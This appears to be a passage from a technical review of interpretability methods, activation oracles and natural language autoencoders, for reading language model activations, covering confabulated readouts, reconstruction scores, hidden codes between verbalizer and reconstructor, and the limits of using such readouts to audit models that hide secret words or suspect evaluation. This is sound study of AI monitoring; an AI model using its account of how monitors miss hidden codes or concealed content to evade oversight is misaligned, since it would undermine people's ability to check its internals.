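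Forced choice recovers some information that the oracle's written answers leave out. Most wrong written answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle still gave the right word the highest score among the 20 candidates. Forced choice also separated right from wrong answers best, and the more confident half of its answers were correct at least 90% of the time. However, an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidates, and forced choice always returns a word from the list, even if the true answer isn't on it.

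Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case on a Taboo test and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct, compared with 46.6% of single answers without the filter. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the same bias affects every sample, as with the oracle that kept answering 10 to arithmetic problems.

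### The wording, the layer and the oracle's training

An oracle's answer also depends on how the researcher phrases the question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a test on activations from a point where the target model had already written its choice, which should have made the choice easy to find. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. An oracle's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, unless the same wording has worked on a case with a known answer. The order of the options can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reversing the two options and averaging the results.

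The choice of layer can make an even larger difference. Torrielli and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3.6-27B found the secret word in 41% of cases when given activations from a layer three quarters of the way through the target model, but in only 6% when given activations from the middle layer. A researcher who tried only the middle layer could wrongly conclude that the model had no secret.

Training an oracle on the particular model under investigation can cause new omissions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports an experiment with versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. In the group with the clearest results, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a version that hid a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a version that hid the same word only 35%. (These scores are higher than in other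 Taboo tests, probably in part because the activations came from the models' replies, which often contained hints.) Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. These oracles probably learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout their training but never helped them answer a training question.

Researchers can directly train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already have. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that this limits the training data and makes the oracle rely more on generalisation. Their natural language autoencoders instead learn mainly by reconstructing activations.

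## Natural language autoencoders and the accuracy of their text

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and released others for open models.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model. One round trip goes like this:

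1. The software takes an activation h from a fixed layer, about two thirds of the way through the Claude models, and rescales it to length 1.
2. It multiplies h by a constant and puts the result in the verbalizer's prompt, in place of one token's embedding. The rest of the prompt asks for four or five snippets that describe the vector.
3. The verbalizer writes a readout z. Its input doesn't include the passage that the activation came from.
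4. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, processes z. A learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into a guess ĥ.

The loss L is the average squared distance between the two activations, ‖h − ĥ‖². To make scores comparable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Nothing in either formula requires the readout to be true, or even readable.

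### Starting from another model's summaries

A fresh copy of the target model responds with nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. In some early runs that started from such a copy, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on examples. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to that point. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This stage alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

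One of these texts describes the arrest of Korean officials in 1519 and breaks off mid-name, at "the Annals of the Jos". According to Opus's summary, the text is in the style of a formal historical chronicle, has to complete the name "Joseon", and should then describe a cabinet meeting.

The prompt asked Opus what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text was cut off, rather than for a plain summary, and invited it to quote examples from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Opus had only the text, so it was guessing about the target model's processing. The verbalizer learned to write the same way, and it kept the style of short paragraphs with topic headings through the rest of training.

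### Learning from the reconstruction error

The main stage uses reinforcement learning and needs no summaries. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several candidate readouts for each activation. Suppose it writes four for the activation at "the" in "Miles Davis plays the", and the reconstructor's errors are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.3. The update makes the second readout more likely because its error is below average, and the third less likely because its error is above average. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same pairs of text and activation by ordinary regression.

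Training also keeps the text fluent with a KL divergence penalty that grows as the verbalizer moves away from its starting version. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

### An independent version with a harsher verdict

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same design and tested it on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. He calls the outputs "very lossy" and says they are usually guesses about the surrounding context. In one text, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the readout at the word "She" described Sarah giving away marbles. It kept a female character giving away countable objects but changed her name and the objects.

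The readouts still differed enough to tell activations apart. Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their readouts, and 95.7% of the rebuilt ones were closer to their own original than to any other. Yet a language model that had to answer simple questions from the readouts did worse than a linear probe on the activations:

| Question about the text | Linear probe | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
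| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

All of these were two-way choices, so the last score is at chance level. Chalnev had trained this version only on English, and the score rose to 78.5% when he added other languages to the training text. The activations already contained the information, but the verbalizer had not been trained to include it in its text.

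### Themes, names and quotations

Researchers can check claims about the passage against the passage itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the verifiable claims from each readout, sort them by how specific they were and judge whether the text supported them. For a passage about Korean historical records, the three levels looked like this:

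| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty |
| Entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation |

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, one readout referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage did not mention. This is the Korean title of the Joseon dynasty's official annals, so anyone who looked it up would find a real work on the right subject. Miles Davis's birthplace was the same kind of addition.

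*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of substitution. The source text explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The readout from an NLA for Qwen indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but gave that name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Because these names contradict each other, a reader would have reason to doubt the readout even without seeing the source.

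Some invented details have no visible link to the prompt. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a readout for a couplet about a carrot quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers look for themes in the readouts rather than single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

That is sensible advice, but themes are more accurate partly because they are less specific. "A historical text", for example, fits many passages. The check also covers only claims about the input. A claim that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a test cannot be compared with any passage, and it could be more or less accurate than the claims researchers can check.

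### Does training make the text more accurate?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the readouts became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat, while the writing got worse.

Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models. One language-model judge compared each claim in a readout with the source text. A second judge was given only the readout and had to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates.

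| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 99% |

A readout can therefore identify its passage very well even when most of its claims are unsupported, because the right subject and genre are often enough to rule out nine other continuations.

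The first judge had only the text up to the point of the activation, and "unsupported" covers everything that this text neither states nor implies. The middle column therefore doesn't measure how often claims about the model are wrong. If a model has written the first line of a couplet and plans to end the second with "rabbit", a correct description of that plan could count as unsupported.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three open models and tracked the errors over time. As the FVE rose, so did an index of defects, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Half of this index consists of writing faults such as repetition and unfinished sentences, so its rise does not necessarily contradict the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report. The share of unsupported claims, and the share of the text they took up, rose by at most 11 percentage points. Different models and judges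 could explain that difference between the two studies. Neither group found that false claims became rarer.

The readouts gained real content in the retraining runs. Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a judge who lent the book. They measured the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer when given the readout for that text, and divided it by the probability when given the readout for the other text. This ratio was typically between two and three at the start of the main training stage, and grew to between three and eleven within a few hundred updates.

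### Claims that recur at neighbouring positions

Many of the NLA's claims are false, but repetition can help a reader sort them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims in the final readout also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

This makes sense if neighbouring activations share the passage's main content while the verbalizer makes up new details each time. But the ten readouts are not independent. They come from the same verbalizer, so any tendency it has, such as using a stock phrase for historical texts, will also recur. The check can also count against correct claims, because a model may hold some information at only one position, and a claim about it would then appear only once. Researchers can also delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, though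 this is a weak test of any single claim.

### Paraphrased, shuffled and translated

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a hidden code (steganography). Word order or odd phrasing might carry information to the reconstructor that no human reader would notice.

To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the readouts, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes should have destroyed a code that depended on exact wording or order, but they lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

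Compressing the readout to two or three sentences did much more damage, as did rewriting it to be coherent, which meant removing claims that contradicted each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the loss, since both changes remove information. But removing the contradictory claims should have done little harm if they were only noise, so some of them apparently help the reconstructor. For instance, three different names for one singer don't help a person, but they may convey that the text is about to give a name.

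The tests also can't detect a code carried by the content of a false claim. If the name "Jungjong" had come to signal something unrelated to that king, a French translation would keep the name and so preserve the signal.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing what a readout described would produce a matching change in the model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the readout already contained several mentions of a rabbit.

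The researchers edited this readout, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, written here as AR, and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then steered the model by adding Δ to its activation at the line break, rescaled to α times the length of that activation.

When α was at least 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

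This is good evidence that the rabbit in the readout corresponds to something the model uses. It doesn't support the rest of the readout, such as the white jacket and an invented request to fix a poem. Both versions of the text included these, so they largely cancel in Δ.

The vector might also have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely in general, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with a second edit. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with instructions that mentioned a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readout and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, although the edit had not added the name of any number. The behaviour itself was fragile and did not appear when they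 used the public version of the model.

### Reasoning steps missing from the text

Activations from a calculation are a harder test, because the interesting content is a series of specific values. Researchers gave open models about 900 competition maths problems and had them answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. They then applied the released NLAs to the last position before the answer and had a language model grade the readouts. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems:

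| Content of the readout | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps towards it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| A fairly coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best readouts, for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. More often, steps were missing. When Gemma had to find the number of diagonals of an octagon, the readout gave the formula n(n − 3)/2 and the answer 20, but not the intermediate values 5 and 40. Gemma may have remembered the answer without calculating it, so the readout could still be accurate.

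The verbalizer may have invented even the steps that do appear. If it can roughly infer the problem and the answer, it can make up steps that connect them, which is easier when the answer is right. To test how well invented readouts would score, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write some from the problem statements alone. A single invented readout usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten led to one that was as good.

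The NLAs are also too imprecise to guarantee that small details survive. The researchers made versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup. For all three NLAs they tested, the average activation over these versions was closer to the actual activations than the NLA's reconstructions were, so the FVE was below zero. An NLA with an error of 0.2 has an FVE of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75 on varied text where guessing the average gives an error of 0.8. On near-identical problems, where guessing the average might give an error of 0.1, the same NLA would have an FVE of 1 − 0.2/0.1 = −1. Gemma's NLA still captured some of the difference between prices, but Qwen's seemed to capture none.

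Readouts would be most useful for explaining wrong answers, but they rarely did so. Among Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set, only two readouts gave reasonable grounds for identifying the mistake. One of these problems was to find the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The readout mentioned pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers, and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number. Editing this confusion out of the readout and steering with the difference vector made Gemma answer 6. But 17% of the vectors made the same way for other problems also corrected the answer, so this success is weaker evidence than it seems.

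None of this shows that the missing steps were in the activations. Chalnev tested this on simple sums, using the activation just before the answer. When the answer had two digits, his readouts never gave it correctly and mostly contained numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the sum. A linear probe on the same activations found the first digit every time, so the readouts clearly omitted information that was there.

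A readout can omit relationships as well as values. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, by jaisood, reports that readouts can name something that influenced a model without indicating whether it changed the answer. Adding a sentence to the readout stating that the influence changed the answer helped the reconstructor no more than adding one stating that it didn't. If the reconstructor doesn't use such a sentence, training doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing it.

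The same experiments cast doubt on how well language models can judge what is missing. When jaisood planted a word in every readout where the influence had changed the answer and in no others, the judge failed to detect it. A language model also produced the grades for the maths problems, so some of the steps it counted as absent may have been present.

### Where the false claims come from

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning directly rewards confabulation, because the rate of false claims hardly changed during this training. They would have expected further training to lower the rate, since removing true claims harms the reconstruction more than removing false ones.

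If so, the verbalizer probably learned this habit from the summaries. Opus could quote a passage accurately because it had the text. The verbalizer has to imitate those summaries from a single activation, which may hold the subject of a quotation but not its words. In that case, it can match the style only by making up the words. The penalty for moving away from the starting version makes this habit harder to unlearn. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they did not study the biases of the summaries carefully. They also used the same summaries for different models and layers, which Kitada (2026), in *Anthropic が提案する LLM の内部状態を自然言語で説明可能にした Natural Language Autoencoders*, lists as another source of bias.

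The way training assigns credit may help false claims persist. Chalnev points out that the score applies to a whole description, not to its individual words. If the best of four readouts about Miles Davis includes an invented birthplace, the update makes that birthplace more likely along with everything else in the readout. These chance effects should even out over many updates, but training also does nothing to remove a claim that doesn't affect the reconstruction.

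Lek and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the reconstruction score, which rewards any cue that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the cue is supported. The score can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and an accurate readout consists of the word "horizontal". This leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. The same guess without the readout also has an average error of 2, so the readout doesn't improve the score even though it rules out half the possibilities.

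Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the readout to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to determine which is right, so the verbalizer gets credit for the word. This method lowered the share of unsupported claims in all three retrained models, from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while the readouts remained about as useful overall. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues note that the new score may also reward unsupported wording.

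A more direct remedy is to penalise claims that contradict the passage, which Kitada lists among the proposals for future work. Lek and colleagues worry that supervision from the source text would bias readouts away from what the activation alone can provide. This risk is greatest if the penalty also covers unsupported claims, because it would then apply when the verbalizer mentions a rabbit that the model had planned but not yet written.

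## What a good reconstruction score shows

A natural language autoencoder scores well when its reconstructor can rebuild an activation from the readout alone. A good score does not prove that the readout describes the activation correctly, although a false description might be expected to lead the reconstructor to the wrong activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected something similar, writing that in theory, claims that don't reflect the activation should contribute little to the reconstruction.

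The weak point in this argument is that the reconstructor learns what the words mean from the verbalizer. Suppose a toy model has two equally common activations, (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for texts about baking. Three verbalizers describe them, each with a reconstructor trained on its readouts:

| Verbalizer | Readout for dogs | Readout for baking | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "dogs" | "baking" | 1 |
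| B | "baking" | "dogs" | 1 |
| C | "Carthage" | "Carthage" | 0 |

Verbalizer B's descriptions are always wrong, but its reconstructor learns that "baking" stands for (1, 0) and makes no errors. Verbalizer C's descriptions carry no information about the activation, so its reconstructor's best guess is the average activation. The score depends on whether the words differ when the activations differ, not on whether the words are true.

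*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves the general version. Any NLA's readouts can be rewritten by a consistent rule that keeps different texts different, with the reconstructor reversing the rule before it starts. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the readouts literally now reads different claims. Even a perfect score therefore can't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't show how often real NLAs end up like verbalizer B. Their training starts from English summaries and penalizes moving away from them, which makes a complete exchange of meanings unlikely.

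Šekrst and Geld make the same point without the mathematics. A good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book without summarising it.

### Starting from false summaries

Researchers tested how far this goes in practice by changing the summaries an NLA first learns from. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for one NLA, and for the other it was told to make every statement false. Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning.

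A language model split the readouts for 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each was true of its source text. The researchers call the claims judged true "plausible", because nobody knows what is true of the activation.

| Summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
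| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The final scores differ by only 0.02, although one NLA makes about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. The ordinary NLA's claims also became less plausible as its score rose. The Opus 4.6 NLA has a lower FVE of 0.61, yet 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details were true of the text. The models and judges differ, so this comparison is only rough.

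The reconstruction can work even when nearly all the claims are false, apparently because it depends mostly on what the readout says about the end of the text. One test passage, about strength training, breaks off partway through the word "exercise". The NLA with the false start described it as a text about a book but correctly gave the final fragment, "exer". Claude had also almost always quoted the ending correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. Earlier work had found that deleting a readout's last paragraph, which covers the final token, ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. An NLA trained on only the last paragraphs of the summaries reached an FVE of 0.67.

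A few true words about the end of the text may therefore account for most of the score. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found something similar on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no readout, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer that quoted the end of the passage could score about as well. Its readout would be true, but the reader would learn nothing from it about how the model had interpreted the passage.

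The false claims may also have helped in the way verbalizer B's do. They were still loosely related to the passage, so the reconstructor could learn what they usually went with. The experiment covers only one small model and a small training set, but one case is enough to show that a score can be high when almost all of the text is false.

### Planted remarks about Carthage

The same researchers also tested whether training removes useless material. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the verbalizer learned to end every readout with it. Reinforcement learning then removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations.

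They then made the remarks harder to remove by having Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. For example, one summary compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 iterations, 9% of readouts still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. At the end, two of 1,000 readouts mentioned the name, one of them in reference to Carthage College, and neither mention was admiring.

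These results fit the false-summary experiment. The readouts were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor, as with verbalizer C. A false claim that changes with the activation does help, so training creates no pressure to remove it. A bias in the summaries could survive in the same way if it varied with the text. Suppose Claude had written "the model suspects a test" in every summary of a formally worded prompt. The phrase would then mark the prompt as formal for the reconstructor, and training might keep it.

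### Deleting true and false claims

Training from deliberately false summaries is an extreme case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a link between the truth of claims and reconstruction in the Opus 4.6 NLA, which had an ordinary start. They deleted single claims from its readouts and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones.

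This is noisy evidence that the reconstructor relies more on true claims than on false ones. The result for related false claims also shows a limit of the method. A king's name that isn't in the passage can still indicate that the passage is about Korean history, so deleting the name makes the reconstruction somewhat worse even though the claim is false.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims instead of deleting them. A language model changed one claim in a readout to a false alternative and left everything else alone. Dingeto then compared the reconstruction scores of the two versions, using

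r = (c − f) / (1 − f),

where c is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and the original activation, measured from the average activation, and f is the same similarity for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers r by more than a chosen threshold. If a readout scores 0.84 and the same readout with a different king scores 0.83, the drop is 0.01, and the king's name is not grounded at a threshold of 0.02.

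Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The readouts had a score of 0.84, but few of their claims were grounded:

| Threshold | Grounded claims |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the score is not very sensitive. In a control, Dingeto appended topics to the readouts and ranked the topics by score, which recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A test that misses so much known content will also miss some grounded claims. It may miss others because of repetition, since a readout that implies a fact in two places still conveys it after one of them changes.

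Edits that change too much can also inflate the share of claims that appear grounded. Only 68.4% of one language model's edits changed the target claim and nothing else, and its oversized edits made that share look about seven times larger. The figures in the table come from a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

Much of the specific content seems to be missing from the activations themselves. After correction for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy, compared with about 18% for the general subject.

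Dingeto also changed whole readouts to see what the score depends on. Paraphrasing them preserved 89% of the score, while masking the content words and leaving words such as "the" and "of" preserved only 4%. The reconstructor therefore responds to meaning, mostly the overall meaning, rather than to exact wording.

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer directly for grounded claims. The training reward rose both times, but the flip audit showed no increase in grounded claims. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

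### False words that work as signals

A grounded claim can also be false. To study such cases, Dingeto built small models that read stories made from a template, so the truth about every story was known. Each story has a name, a place and an object, followed later by an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the object but before the activity, then trained an NLA on these activations in the usual way. Its readout for one story scored 0.94:

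| Item | Story | Readout | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The one true claim hardly affects the score, while three false ones affect it a lot. The word "paint" affects it most, although the model had not yet read anything about the activity and couldn't have represented it. The verbalizer and the reconstructor have come to use these words to signal something else. Dingeto calls this a private code, and such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

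One can confirm that a code is private by giving the readouts to an independent reconstructor that has never seen this verbalizer's output. When Dingeto did this, the share of grounded claims among the coded items fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a weaker reconstructor.

This swap can detect codes carried by false claims, which the paraphrasing tests of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would miss. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used a similar swap on two released NLAs, with a reconstructor from another family of NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor performed as well as the original. For Gemma 3 12B, the original did better in some tests, which suggests that the text used some conventions specific to that NLA.

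But private codes did not explain the main failure in that study. In its tests, a judge received a readout and several short accounts of a conversation, one true and the others with one or two claims changed, and had to rank the true account first. The score is the improvement over a judge with shuffled readouts, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If a judge succeeds 30% of the time with shuffled readouts and 44% with the right ones, the score is (44 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 20%.

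Readouts greatly helped identify which conversation an account described, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They helped much less in telling the true account from similar false ones. A language model given the readouts gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when given the transcript. This gap is expected, because training rewards identifying an activation but does not reward ruling out a similar, false account.

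Some things can't be determined from the transcript, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. In a further test, a linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the hint never appeared in the readouts.

### One name or every name

Dingeto's audit suggests that specific details hardly matter to the reconstruction, but another experiment seems to show the opposite. A researcher trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B and rewrote 400 of its readouts in two ways. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by 0.072. On NLAs released by Anthropic, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

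The two experiments use different scores. If the rebuilt and original activations are about equally far from the average, and f is close to zero (as it was in Dingeto's audit), then

FVE ≈ 2r − 1.

A drop of 0.01 in Dingeto's score is then a drop of about 0.02 in FVE. Suppose a readout contains ten specifics, and flipping any one of them lowers r by 0.01. None of them would count as grounded, even at the lowest threshold. But if the effects add up, flipping all ten would lower r by 0.1 and FVE by about 0.2, close to the drop of 0.219 in the other experiment.

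The real effects may not simply add up. If a readout contains three Korean names, changing one leaves two that still point to Korea, while changing all three leaves nothing that does. The combined loss could then be much larger than the sum of the single losses.

The edits also differ in kind. In one readout, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and Redmond became Austin, and the FVE fell by 0.89. That edit changed the subject from maps to payments as well as the specifics. Rewriting the same readout's "technical geospatial context" as a "financial accounting scenario" lowered the FVE by only 0.003, presumably because "Bing Maps" still identified the subject. Replacing all quotations may also have changed the quoted final token, on which the reconstruction depends heavily. Most of Dingeto's flips would not have changed that token.

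The target models differ too, but this probably matters less, since the released NLAs showed the same pattern as the one for Qwen 3.6 27B. The results are compatible if names and numbers together convey much of the general subject but few of them matter individually. To test this, one could change one name or number, then several, then all of them in the same readouts, while keeping the final quotation fixed and using the same score throughout.

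Neither result justifies trusting a name in a readout. A language-model judge found that about 90% of the specific claims in the readouts for Qwen 3.6 27B had no support in the source text, but the reconstruction still depended on them.

### Rewarding correct facts

The same researcher then added a fact-checking term to the verbalizer's reward. It is the share of names and numbers in the readout that also appear in the source text. If a readout mentions "Jake" and "17" and the text contains only "Jake", the term is 0.5.

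| Further training steps | Names and numbers found in the text | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

Accuracy on this measure more than tripled while the FVE barely changed. Two NLAs with the same reconstruction score can therefore differ greatly in how many of the names they give are correct.

The improvement has two possible explanations. The verbalizer never sees the source text, so it may have learned to report names that were already in the activation. It may also have learned to leave out names it was likely to get wrong. A readout with one correct name out of eight scores 0.125, and dropping five of the wrong ones raises this to 0.333 without adding any correct information. Counting the correct names in each readout would distinguish between these explanations. The measure also counts a name as correct when the statement containing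 it is false, such as one that gives a person the wrong job.

Bazzani and Mossing had a related problem with a broader reward, in which a judge scored every claim it could check against the text and against four continuations written by the target model. The continuations partly address Lek and colleagues' worry that such a reward would punish a verbalizer for mentioning something the model plans to write. But claims the judge could not check, such as those about the model's inner state, had no effect on the score.

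When Bazzani and Mossing used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but the readouts became vague. One passage announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA with the extra reward mentioned a "likely university setting", which is correct but much less specific. Using the reward only for a final 50 iterations made claims substantially more accurate and the text only slightly vaguer, although the readouts less often reported concepts that they had added by steering.

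Bazzani and Mossing also tracked what readers could learn from the readouts during ordinary training. Every measure of this improved over the first 100 iterations. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but the readouts became worse at conveying how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful to the reconstructor may have displaced information useful to an auditor.

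### Training the target model instead

All these remedies change the verbalizer or its reward. Dingeto proposes changing the target model, so that chosen content stays easy to read from its activations. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to a middle layer while the model trains. The model then minimises

L = L_text + w · L_content,

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_content is the classifiers' error in recognising the chosen content, and w sets how much that error counts. The classifiers learn from known facts about the text, such as whether a certain word occurred recently. They read the activation directly, so there is no readout in between that could carry a private code.

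Dingeto had first tried the more obvious approach of moving the model's activations towards their own reconstructions. This removed information that probes could previously read. A reconstruction lacks whatever the readout left out, so moving an activation towards it removes that content from the model too. The score could then improve because there was less to describe.

RECAP worked almost perfectly on the story models. New probes could read all the chosen content, new NLAs described it correctly, and no private codes appeared. The model's loss on text rose by only 0.001 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms).

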